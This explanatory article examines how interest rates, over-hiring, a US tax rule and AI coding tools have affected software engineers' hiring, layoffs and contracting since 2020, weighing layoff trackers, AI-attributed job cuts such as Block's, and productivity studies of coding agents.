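# How AI coding tools and layoffs change software engineers' work, contracting and career security

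## What has happened to software engineers' jobs since 2020?

Some software engineers work for technology companies such as Microsoft or Meta, and many others work for banks, hospitals, shops and governments. Since 2020 their job market has gone through a hiring boom, a steep fall in recruitment and several waves of layoffs. Over the same years, AI programming tools went from finishing a line of code to carrying out whole tasks. Most of the good data on these changes comes from the United States.

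### The hiring boom and its end

When the pandemic began in early 2020, shopping, office work and entertainment moved online, and companies that made software hired to keep up. US software job postings on the job site Indeed peaked on 28 February 2022 at 2.3 times their level on 1 February 2020, according to *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026), a blog post based on Indeed's index of postings and official statistics.

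Two weeks later the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began to raise interest rates. Its rate rose from 0.08% to 5.33% in about a year and a half, and the European Central Bank raised its rate from −0.50% to 4%. Interest rates matter a good deal to software companies because they pay to develop a program now and earn money from it later. A million dollars due in five years is worth a million today at zero interest, but only about $780,000 at 5%. A project that would barely have covered the cost of its engineers at the old rate would lose money at the new one. Job postings peaked slightly before the first rise, but the Federal Reserve had been signalling it for months.

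A change in tax law may have added to the pressure. From 2022, US companies had to spread the tax deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once, until Congress reversed the rule in July 2025. Pallás looked for a serious study of the rule's effect on hiring and found none.

ChatGPT, the chat program that brought AI to a mass public, came out on 30 November 2022. Software job postings had already fallen 39% from their peak by then, which made up 53% of the total decline, so chat assistants cannot have started the decline. The cause of the remaining 47% is harder to determine from the dates, because AI tools were spreading while interest rates were still rising.

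### The layoffs, 2022 to 2026

Meta made one of the first very large cuts on 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees* (Zuckerberg, 2022) announced that the company would lay off more than 11,000 people, about 13% of its workforce. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had expected the pandemic's surge in online commerce to last and had invested accordingly. "I got this wrong," he wrote. He also extended a hiring freeze into 2023 and warned that recruiters would lose their jobs at a higher rate than other staff because Meta would be hiring fewer people.

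Layoffs peaked in 2023, when Meta and Microsoft each laid off more than 10,000 people, according to Robison (2024). The tracking site Layoffs.fyi counted 262,682 layoffs across the industry that year, according to IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025). The site's totals fell to 152,922 in 2024 and 122,606 in 2025, as IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026) reported.

The biggest employers still kept cutting jobs. Microsoft announced 15,000 cuts in 2025, and Amazon announced 14,000 that October and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some of the most coveted jobs in America aren’t safe anymore*. By September 2026, Oracle had cut nearly 21,000 jobs that year, Dell 11,000 and Meta 10,400, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026). The average cut per employer also rose,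 from 441 people in 2025 to 476 in 2026, by IBTimes UK's calculation. Over these years, the reasons employers gave shifted from over-hiring towards AI, though stated reasons are weak evidence of the real ones.

The wider American economy was not in a slump at the time. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026 and unemployment stood at 4.1% (Blake, 2026, *List of companies laying off employees in December*). Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tallies the job cuts US employers announce, found that by the end of November technology companies had announced 16% more cuts than a year earlier, while employers as a whole had announced 41% fewer (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

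### What a layoff count contains

The jobs platform TrueUp counted 196,349 people affected by layoffs at technology companies in 2026 up to 23 October. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026), which reports the figure, notes that it includes cuts that companies have announced but not yet made, and that it covers every kind of job at those companies. The total therefore includes recruiters as well as engineers, and it leaves out engineers who lose jobs at other employers, such as hospitals.

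Trackers also disagree with each other. CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) gives TrueUp's total for 2025 as about 246,000, roughly double the Layoffs.fyi figure for that year. Part of the gap must come from how each tracker counts a single large layoff. CFO Brew, using TrueUp's data, put Oracle's March 2026 cuts at 30,000 jobs, while Free Press Journal's list, from Layoffs.fyi, put Oracle's cuts at about 21,000 for the year to September.

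Layoffs.fyi is a database that the startup founder Roger Lee has run since March 2020. It covers companies worldwide but includes only layoffs that have been reported in the press, announced by the company or otherwise verified. Lee describes the result as a likely undercount. The running total for a year can also fall. It dropped from 125,759 people on 6 August 2026 to 123,305 on 2 September, even though the number of companies listed rose from 264 to 289, most likely because entries were revised. Such counts are good enough to show that layoffs were far worse in 2023 than in 2025, but they don't show how many engineers lost their jobs.

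### The tools over the same years

GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 and put it on general sale a year later. Early Copilot was a coding assistant, an AI tool that suggests or explains code while a person writes it. When an engineer started typing a function, Copilot proposed the next few lines in grey, and the engineer pressed a key to accept them or kept typing.

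With ChatGPT and its rivals, an engineer could also paste in an error message and ask what had gone wrong, or describe a function in English and copy out the answer. During 2023 and 2024, the makers of code editors built this kind of chat into their products, but a person still had to put each piece of code in place, run it and check whether it worked.

Coding agents took over much of that carrying. A coding agent is an AI tool that does a whole programming task. Given a request such as "fix the bug that logs users out on Fridays", it finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads any error messages and tries again. It then hands the finished change to a person or another program for review. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, in early 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex that spring.

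Coding agents have improved quickly since then. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical tasks at a computer's command line, agents went from solving 20% to solving 77.3% in a year, according to Stanford University's AI Index of April 2026, cited by Pallás. By that autumn, agents were writing nearly all the code at some companies. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic builds coding agents and so has a strong reason to use them heavily. The share is probably much lower at a typical bank or insurer.

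There is no simple pattern between the arrival of AI coding tools and changes in software jobs. Copilot went on sale when job postings were already falling. Chat assistants spread in 2023, the worst year for layoffs. Agents arrived in 2025, which had the lowest Layoffs.fyi total of the three years after the first big cuts.

### What an engineer does besides typing code

Writing code is only part of a software engineer's job, so the share of code that AI tools write doesn't measure how much of the job they do. Suppose an online shop wants to let customers split a bill between two payment cards. Somebody has to find out whether customers want this, and decide what should happen if the shop charges one card and the bank then refuses the other. Engineers share this work of deciding what to build with product managers and the people who run the business.

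Next, the engineers design the feature. They decide which of the shop's systems will hold the half-finished payment and how the systems will exchange information, and they consider how hard the design will be to change in three years. An engineer, or now an agent, then writes the code. A second engineer reviews it before it joins the main program, looking for mistakes and anything that colleagues will struggle to maintain. The team tests the feature on ordinary cases and awkward ones, such as an expired card or a customer who closes the page halfway through. Once the feature is live, the engineers release updates and watch for failures, and on many teams they take turns being on call at night.

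Agents now do some of the testing and reviewing too, so the division between typing code and the rest of the job keeps shifting. But some employers find good judgement scarcer. Gergely Orosz, a former engineer, spoke with more than 50 hiring managers and engineers for his newsletter report *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3* (Orosz, 2026). A technical lead at a Los Angeles startup called "taste + trust" the hardest thing to hire for, and would rather hire someone with good judgement who lagged behind on AI than someone with an elaborate set-up of agents.

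### Permanent, contract and freelance work

Engineers sell this work under several arrangements. A permanent employee has a job with no end date. A contract engineer works for a fixed period or on one project, either directly for the client or through an agency. In a contract-to-hire arrangement the contract doubles as a trial, usually of some months, after which the client may offer a permanent post. A freelancer is a self-employed contract engineer who finds separate clients, often through an online platform. The usual American terms look like this:

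| Arrangement | Who pays the engineer | Who bears idle time | Who provides benefits | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | The employer, by salary | The employer, until it decides to cut jobs | The employer: usually health insurance, paid leave and a pension plan, often shares | Resignation, dismissal, layoff or retirement |
| Agency contract | The agency, which bills the client at a higher rate | Mostly the engineer, between assignments | The agency, usually on thinner terms | The term runs out, or the client cancels early |
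| Contract-to-hire | The agency during the trial, then the client | The engineer, if no offer follows | The agency first, the client after hiring | A permanent offer, or the end of the trial |
| Freelance | Each client, against an invoice | The freelancer | The freelancer buys them | The work is complete, or the client stops ordering |

In nearly every US state, an employer may end a permanent job at any time, and severance pay is mostly a matter of company policy. Meta's severance terms in 2022 were generous, with 16 weeks of base pay, two more weeks for each year of service, and six months of health cover for the family. In his letter, Zuckerberg also offered help to staff on work visas, who have a limited time to stay in the country after their job ends. Contract engineers can seldom expect anything similar from the client when an assignment ends.

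Agency and vendor staff can work alongside permanent employees for years and do much the same job. Justin Kirkwood, a technical project manager who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer, worked on Meta's Seattle campus for an outside vendor. He saw Meta lay off 11,000 people in 2022, his first year there, and lost his own job in early 2026. A tracker that records layoffs by employer would probably not list a loss like his under Meta, and may well miss it altogether.

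### Fewer hires and more layoffs

A company's headcount changes by the number of people it hires minus the number of separations, which are jobs that end for any reason, including layoff, dismissal, resignation and retirement. Headcount can therefore fall by the same amount with or without layoffs. If 120 of a firm's 1,000 engineers leave voluntarily each year and the firm stops hiring, it has 880 engineers after a year without laying anyone off, and the people harmed are outsiders looking for work. If the firm instead replaces everyone who leaves but lays off 120 others, it also ends with 880, but 120 engineers lose their jobs and 120 outsiders are hired.

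Since 2022, the US software job market has looked more like a hiring freeze than mass layoffs. Software job postings fell by around 70% from their peak and have since partly recovered. US Bureau of Labor Statistics data show that employment in the computer systems design and related services industry fell 5%, from 2.48 million in March 2023 to 2.36 million in September 2026. Pallás concluded that companies cut hiring much more than they cut staff.

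That is probably right, but the two percentages measure different things. Job postings are a rough proxy for new hires, because a company can fill ten posts from one advertisement or advertise a post it never means to fill. Greenhouse, a recruitment-software firm, estimated that 18% to 22% of the postings on its platform were for jobs that companies never meant to fill. The employment figure counts people already employed in the industry, including accountants and sales staff, but leaves out engineers at banks and shops.

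When hiring slows, fewer people resign, because there are fewer jobs to move to. If 60 engineers leave the imaginary firm instead of 120, it still has 940 after a complete hiring freeze, so its headcount hardly shows how bad things have become for applicants. Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, described workers to The Philadelphia Inquirer in early 2026 as "clinging to their jobs". An engineer at a startup that was trying to recruit told Orosz the same. One manager in Seattle had received 800 applications for a single engineering post in three months, many of them from people with solid experience at large companies. Engineers who build AI systems, however, reported the best market they had ever seen. Orosz's contacts chose to get in touch, so their accounts are examples rather than a representative sample of the market.

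Official layoff figures also require care. USAFacts' *How many people are laid off in the each month?* (2026) explains that the US government's monthly count of "layoffs and discharges" includes people dismissed for poor performance as well as those whose jobs were eliminated. Buyouts are sometimes counted as layoffs too. McIntyre's *Google Joins The Surge Of Tech Layoffs* (2026), citing Reuters, treated Google's November 2026 offer of "voluntary exit packages" as layoffs. An employee who accepts such an offer has agreed to leave, so the departure is a separation but not strictly a layoff, even if the employer wanted to eliminate the job.

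### Feelings, records and causes

Discussions of AI and engineers' jobs often mix up what engineers feel, what the records show, and what AI has caused. Surveys and interviews can show how engineers feel. A program manager at Microsoft told The Philadelphia Inquirer of doing everything possible to avoid dismissal "with very little confidence that I can". That is good evidence of fear but little evidence of the actual risk. Assessing the risk requires payrolls, official statistics and job postings, which show how many people firms hired and how many left, but rarely why.

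The question about causes is the hardest to answer because it depends on what would have happened to the same jobs without AI. A firm that cuts 500 engineers in the month it buys a coding agent might have cut them anyway because its borrowing costs had risen. To tell the difference, researchers have to find a comparison group of firms or workers that the tools affected less but that faced the same interest rates, tax rules and after-effects of the boom.

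## How many of the layoffs did AI cause?

Most answers to this question start from a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm counted 142,393 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, about 21% of all announced cuts. In November, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, or 28% of the month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

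### How the Challenger count works

When an employer announces job cuts, the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the number, the industry, the place and the reason the employer gives. It added AI to its list of reasons in 2023. The *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) notes that the firm records the announced figure even when an employer gives a range or a plan that will take years. In November 2026 the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, so many of the people affected will still have their jobs for years.

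Employers have blamed AI much more often over time:

| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 1,483,035 | 16,989 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 20.6% |

The press figures for 2026 agree with earlier reports from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 71,825 AI-related cuts from 2023 to the end of 2025. Adding the 142,393 reported for 2026 gives 214,218, the running total that Human Resources Director printed. AI's share jumped partly because other cuts fell. The Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government accounted for 293,753 cuts in 2025, and without them AI's share that year would have been 6%.

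Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts by the end of November 2026, 26% of the national total, Blumenfeld reported on the firm's site. The firm's tables don't show whether AI explains most of these cuts or whether most of the people were engineers, because they list industries and reasons separately and don't list occupations. In November, technology companies announced 6,949 cuts. Even if AI was the stated reason for all of them, at least two thirds of that month's AI-related cuts came from other industries.

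The figures for each reason in the August report add up exactly to the total, so each cut also appears under only one reason. If a company cuts 1,000 jobs partly because sales have fallen and partly because it has bought coding agents, all 1,000 go under one heading. There is no heading for pandemic over-hiring or interest rates, so cuts made for those reasons probably go under "restructuring" or "cost-cutting". The AI figure can also be too low, because it leaves out cuts where a company replaces staff with software but calls it a restructuring.

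The monthly number of job cuts that employers blame on AI varies far more than the use of AI could. It was 142 in December 2025, a record 38,579 in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can cause swings like these.

Official statistics show no matching surge in job losses. New weekly claims for unemployment benefit stood at 181,000 around the start of December, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). Hiring was weak, though, and employers shed a net 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, said of the idea that AI is replacing workers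 en masse, "we are not seeing that in the labor data". However, a downturn in a small occupation such as software engineering might not show up in these national figures.

### What "caused by AI" can mean

Imagine a software company that lays off 100 of its 500 engineers and gives AI as the reason. That could mean any of these:

- Replacement: coding agents already do the work that the 100 engineers did.
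- Anticipation: the managers expect agents to be able to do it soon, and the remaining engineers cover the gap until then.
- Reallocation: the company wants the salary money for data centres or a new AI product, and no agent takes over the engineers' work.
- AI washing: the company hired too many people or lost a big customer, and AI makes a better story.

If coding agents had not been invented, the engineers would have kept their jobs, at least for a while, in every case except AI washing. A real layoff can combine several of these cases, and even the managers may not know how much each contributed.

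### Block's 4,000 cuts

Block, which runs the payment services Square and Cash App, made the most discussed AI layoff of 2026. In February its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told staff that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000, according to Fox Business' *Jack Dorsey cuts nearly half of Block workforce amid major AI overhaul*. He told shareholders that a much smaller team using the AI tools Block was building could do more and do it better, Capital Brief reported.

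Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, made the company's case to Estrada (2026) in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*. Staff had been using Goose, an AI agent that Block built, for about 18 months. Ahuja said developer productivity had risen 40% per engineer since September, and that a risk model that once took a full quarter to build now took a fraction of that time. She answered suspicions of ordinary over-hiring by pointing to gross profit per employee, which was about $500,000 in 2019 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets.

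The rise in gross profit per employee from $1 million to $2 million comes mostly from the staff cuts themselves. Block forecast 18% more gross profit and cut about 40% of its staff, which would nearly double the ratio (1.18 / 0.6 = 1.97) whatever the reason for the layoffs. The earlier rise is better evidence, but Block was already holding down its headcount in those years. Fortune (2024) reported that by late 2024 Dorsey had laid off more than 1,000 people over several rounds and strictly capped hiring.

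Block had also grown from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,428 at the end of 2022, partly because it bought the lender Afterpay (Malik, 2026). Even after the layoffs, it had roughly 50% more employees than in 2019. Dorsey conceded that Block had over-hired during the pandemic and had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, a mistake he said it corrected in 2024. But he argued that blaming over-hiring alone "misses all the complexity" of a company that had moved into lending and banking. The Decoder concluded that AI could not be the main reason for a cut of this size.

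Over-hiring explains why Block had people to spare, but it explains less well why the company cut them in February 2026, more than a year after Dorsey capped hiring. Dorsey's account of how the leaders chose the number fits better with cuts made in anticipation of what AI would do. According to Fortune (2026), they asked how many people they would need if they were building the company that day with the latest AI tools, and arrived at a cut of 40%. That number was a forecast for a redesigned company, not a count of jobs that Goose had taken over. They left a margin for mistakes, and Dorsey admitted that they had made some. His account is not easy to reconcile with Ahuja's, who told Estrada that there was no percentage target from the top and that leaders across the company had built the plans from the ground up.

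What happened after Block's layoffs doesn't settle whether AI caused them. Block rehired about four people within weeks, including one who was told that the layoff had been a clerical error, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). There was no sign of the mass rehiring that would follow if the company had cut far too many jobs. In the third quarter, gross profit was 22% higher than a year earlier and spending on product development was 11% lower. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), took this as a sign that AI was filling the gap left by the laid-off staff. But Block would have produced the same results if it had employed 4,000 people it didn't need. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, credited the growth to Cash App and steady consumer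 spending.

Block has managed with far fewer people, though nobody outside the company can tell how much of that is due to AI. The most plausible explanation is that Block was overstaffed and that its leaders' faith in AI determined when and how deeply they cut.

### The case for AI washing

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) describe the stories of AI-driven mass layoffs in software as classic AI washing. They report finding the same mismatch between headline and reality in every such story they examined. On Block, they quote Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team who saw "very limited gains in productivity" from AI and quit despite being offered a 75% raise to stay. Her account directly contradicts Ahuja's, although she is only one person on one team.

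Their next example is Snap, the maker of Snapchat, which laid off about 1,000 people in April 2026. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI and said that it generated 65% of the company's new code. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, that Snap has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and that about 150 of the cuts fell on its augmented-reality division. If AI were doing programmers' work, they argue, the cuts should have fallen on programmers throughout the company. The investor's campaign is strong evidence for another motive. The augmented-reality cuts are weaker evidence because they don't explain the other 850 or so layoffs.

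Intuit, which makes accounting software, announced 3,000 cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the press connected the two. Intuit's chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing management layers and jobs that mainly involved coordination. Narayanan and Kapoor accept his denial but reject what Dorsey and Spiegel said. This is somewhat reasonable, because a chief executive who expects investors to like an AI story gives up that advantage by denying it. But a denial can also spare a company bad publicity, so it doesn't prove that AI played no part in the cuts.

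In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people receive that explanation better than financial trouble. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said he had asked companies preparing AI layoffs whether they had a tested AI system ready to take over the jobs, and nine times out of ten they did not.

Layoff notices are another source of evidence. US law requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and in March 2025 New York added a box to its form for job losses due to "technological innovation or automation", with a menu for specifying AI. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only the coffee maker Nespresso had. Its notice covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the state over the period, or about 0.2%.

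The share of cuts blamed on AI in the 2026 Challenger count is around a hundred times higher than in the New York figure. The two figures cover different places and periods, but both depend on what employers choose to disclose. Mentioning AI in an announcement to investors may raise a company's share price. Reporting it to the state labour department brings no such benefit, and an employer may worry that ticking the box on the form will attract attention. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may be under-reporting, so the New York figure is best treated as a minimum.

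By contrast, in another of their surveys, of over 1,000 executives around the world, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor take this gap as a sign that executives have fallen for misleading stories about AI. They may be right, but "AI washing" is the wrong name for these layoffs, because an employer who cuts jobs based on a mistaken forecast isn't making up an excuse, and the layoffs would not have happened without AI.

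Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, told Nickelsburg that AI has so far had only "anticipatory effects" on tech jobs (*In the wake of layoffs, some tech workers are exploring new careers*). Simon sees no strong evidence that companies are replacing workers with AI. Companies are betting that they will be able to, or that AI will at least make their current staff more productive, so they are laying people off and slowing hiring before the gains have fully arrived.

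Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has indirectly caused some job losses. Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answered each other's questions, laid off workers after AI reduced demand for their services. IBM and SAP have moved jobs from older products to the AI products they sell. Nickelsburg also reported that technology companies were using layoffs to free up billions of dollars for data centres. Engineers laid off for that reason lost their jobs because of AI, even if no AI agent can do their work.

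Layoffs may also be a poor measure of AI's effects. A company that lays off experienced staff loses their knowledge of its systems and has to pay severance. It can avoid the severance by freezing hiring instead. Block's restructuring cost about $495 million, or roughly $120,000 for each job cut. Separations did not rise at firms that adopted GitHub Copilot.

### Over-hiring, interest rates and tax

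Older causes explain nearly all of the layoffs of 2022 to 2024. Employers blamed AI for only about one announced cut in 90 in 2023 and 2024, and coding agents were not yet in wide use. Many companies had hired for a boom that ended, and Zuckerberg admitted in 2022 that Meta was one of them. As late as November 2025, Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said that "some industries are correcting after the hiring boom of the pandemic" (Bloomberg, *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years*, 2025).

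Over-hiring and interest rates are hard to separate, so it makes little sense to give each its own percentage of the layoffs. Cheap money paid for much of the hiring, in years when many founders ran their companies on what Malik calls "weird auto-hyperdrive". When rates rose, many of the people hired in those years became surplus.

The tax rule that Congress passed in 2017 and that took effect in 2022 could leave companies short of cash. Under the old rule, a startup that earned $1 million in a year and spent all of it on American developers could deduct the full $1 million, so it had no taxable profit and paid no federal tax on profits. Under the new rule, it could deduct only 10% of those salaries in the first year, 20% in each of the next four, and the last 10% in the sixth. It therefore had a taxable profit of $900,000 in the first year and owed $189,000 at the federal rate of 21%, though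 it had already spent everything it earned.

If the startup's income and salaries stayed the same, its tax bill would shrink each year as deductions from earlier years built up, and would reach zero in the sixth. So the rule hurt most in 2022 and 2023, and it hurt young companies with little cash much more than it hurt Microsoft or Meta. Companies had to spread the cost of developers abroad over 15 years. In July 2025, Congress reversed the rule only for work done in the United States, which gave companies a new reason to employ engineers there.

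The timing suggests that the tax rule made the early layoffs somewhat worse but had little to do with the recent ones, because technology companies announced more cuts in 2026, after the rule changed, than in 2025. Over-hiring also becomes a weaker explanation each year, since companies have had several chances to correct it. Either AI, or the expectation of it, became a more important cause in 2026, or employers needed a new explanation because the old one was no longer convincing, and probably both are true.

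### What the evidence allows

AI caused very few of the layoffs between 2022 and 2024. In 2026, US employers blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced, but this doesn't mean that AI replaced 142,393 workers. The share of cuts in which AI had already taken over the work is probably much smaller, perhaps nearer to the New York figure than to the Challenger one. The share is larger if cuts due to expectations about AI or spending on it also count, and it could exceed a fifth if many employers report such cuts as "restructuring". The survey of executives can't narrow this range because it counts executives, not jobs. There is no reliable figure for software engineers under any of these definitions.

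An engineer laid off because of a forecast about AI loses the same salary and health insurance as one replaced by a working agent. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, the employer may hire again, but not necessarily the same people. Ahuja expected Block's new hiring to be mainly in sales and AI engineering, which is little help to someone who maintained its older systems. She also acknowledged that the remaining employees would have more work in the near term. Coding agents have improved since February 2026, and they may now be able to do some of the work that Block's leaders had only forecast.

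## Does faster coding mean fewer engineers?

Suppose coding agents let 100 engineers do work that used to take 150. An employer with 150 engineers could cut 50 jobs, or it could keep everyone and produce 50% more software. Which happens more often depends largely on how much more software customers want when it gets cheaper.

### From faster work to jobs

AI can change the number of engineers in three steps:

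1. Each piece of software takes less labour.
2. Software gets cheaper, so customers order more of it.
3. Tasks move between roles, for example when a manager starts to write code.

A short formula combines the saving in labour with the growth in demand. Suppose AI multiplies output per engineer by A, and companies pass the whole saving on to customers, so that the price of software falls to 1/A of its old level. The customers' response depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is the same at every price, customers buy A^e times as much software. Each engineer makes A times as much, so the number of engineers changes by this factor:

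A^e / A = A^(e − 1)

If A = 1.5 and e = 0.5, the factor is 0.82, or about 18% fewer engineers. If e = 1.5, it is 1.22, or about 22% more. If e = 1, the number of engineers stays the same, because customers' total spending on software doesn't change and pays for the same number of engineers.

The formula leaves out, among other things, the other costs of software. Suppose engineers' pay makes up only half the price, and the rest covers servers, sales staff and other costs that AI doesn't reduce. A 50% gain in output per engineer then lowers the price by only 17%. With e = 1.5, customers buy 31% more software, and companies need 12% fewer engineers instead of 22% more. The elasticity would have to be above about 2.2 for employment to grow. Companies with little competition may also keep the savings as profit, in which case demand hardly grows.

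The formula also treats all engineers as interchangeable and compares only the situations before and after. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that models of this kind miss the period in between, when displaced workers may be unemployed or lack the skills for the new jobs. Demand may also take years to respond. A hospital that could now afford its own scheduling system still has to think of the idea, find the budget and commission the work. Employers could therefore lay off engineers this year and be short of them in ten years.

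### When coding is only part of the work

Output per engineer rises much less than coding speed, because engineers also do other work. If coding takes 30% of an engineer's time and becomes three times as fast, it then takes 10% of the original total. The other 70% stays the same, so the same work takes 80% of the time and output rises by 25% (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 43%.

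The result depends heavily on the share of their time that engineers spend coding. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that put this share at 9% to 61%, depending on the study. If coding were instant, output would rise by 10% at the low end of that range and by 156% at the high end. These figures hold only if the rest of the job takes no longer than before, which may not be true if engineers have to check more code that they didn't write.

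### How much more engineers produce

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. People still quote that result, but the tools in the trial are now long out of date.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial, and this time AI cut their time per task by 18%. It cut the 47 new developers' time by 4%. Both estimates have wide margins of error that include no saving.

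AI probably saved more time than the study measured. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

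A METR (2026) researcher got a much higher estimate by taking 5,305 records of seven colleagues using Claude Code and having an AI model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which the researcher treated as a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain. Time savings can overstate that gain because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about the value of what they produced as well as their speed. In its example, a researcher uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard they would never have built by hand, so the hours saved greatly overstate the dashboard's value. For this reason, A in the employment formula should measure value.

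Larger studies of real projects have found big increases in code and smaller increases in finished software. For *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared how their output changed.

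Developers who used every generation of AI coding tools, from early assistants to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes). They wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests (proposed changes for colleagues to review). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (the packaged versions that users install).

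Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human work. If a 1% increase in code would normally raise output at the next stage by 0.5%, then by their formula an unlimited supply of code would raise that output by only 26%.

That calculation holds human effort at later stages fixed. Engineers who spend less time typing can spend more time reviewing, so the bottleneck may ease as teams reorganise. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure, because one release can contain far more than another. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project. The researchers matched developers on recent activity to reduce this problem.

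*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the change for longer, at a single mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. The study tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly reached its target after ten months. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

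To estimate AI's part in this, He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared the change in pull requests among developers who had started to use AI with the change over the same period among colleagues whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI increased a developer's pull requests by 46%. Two stricter versions of the method put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically conclusive, though He and colleagues think these versions understate an effect that grows with use.

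The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which is discouraging for a bank that runs on decades-old software. The company also put no limit on engineers' use of AI, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry. Its spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer per month, or about $10,000 a year, which reduces the savings it could pass on to customers.

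The company's team doesn't seem to have shrunk. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number per developer doubled, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by roughly half. Some of the additional people may have been existing staff who had not written code before.

The formula gives very different results with these different measures of output:

| Measure of output | A | If e = 0.5 | If e = 1.5 |
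|---|---|---|---|
| Releases (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.3 | 12% fewer engineers | 14% more |
| Pull requests at one company (He and colleagues) | 1.46 | 17% fewer | 21% more |
| Commits (Demirer and colleagues) | 2.8 | 40% fewer | 67% more |

Releases are probably closest to what customers pay for, so the first row is the most realistic for the tools of early 2026. Agents have improved since then, but a larger A only makes the change in employment larger. Whether employment rises or falls depends on e, which none of these studies measured.

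### "Decide, execute, deliver"

Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for engineers to hold up and perhaps grow. They describe software development as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, designing and writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails. AI has shrunk the middle layer, but the other two depend on a deep understanding of the code and the business. Fortune (2026) described a slide in which Narayanan showed the middle layer much thinner and the outer two thicker.

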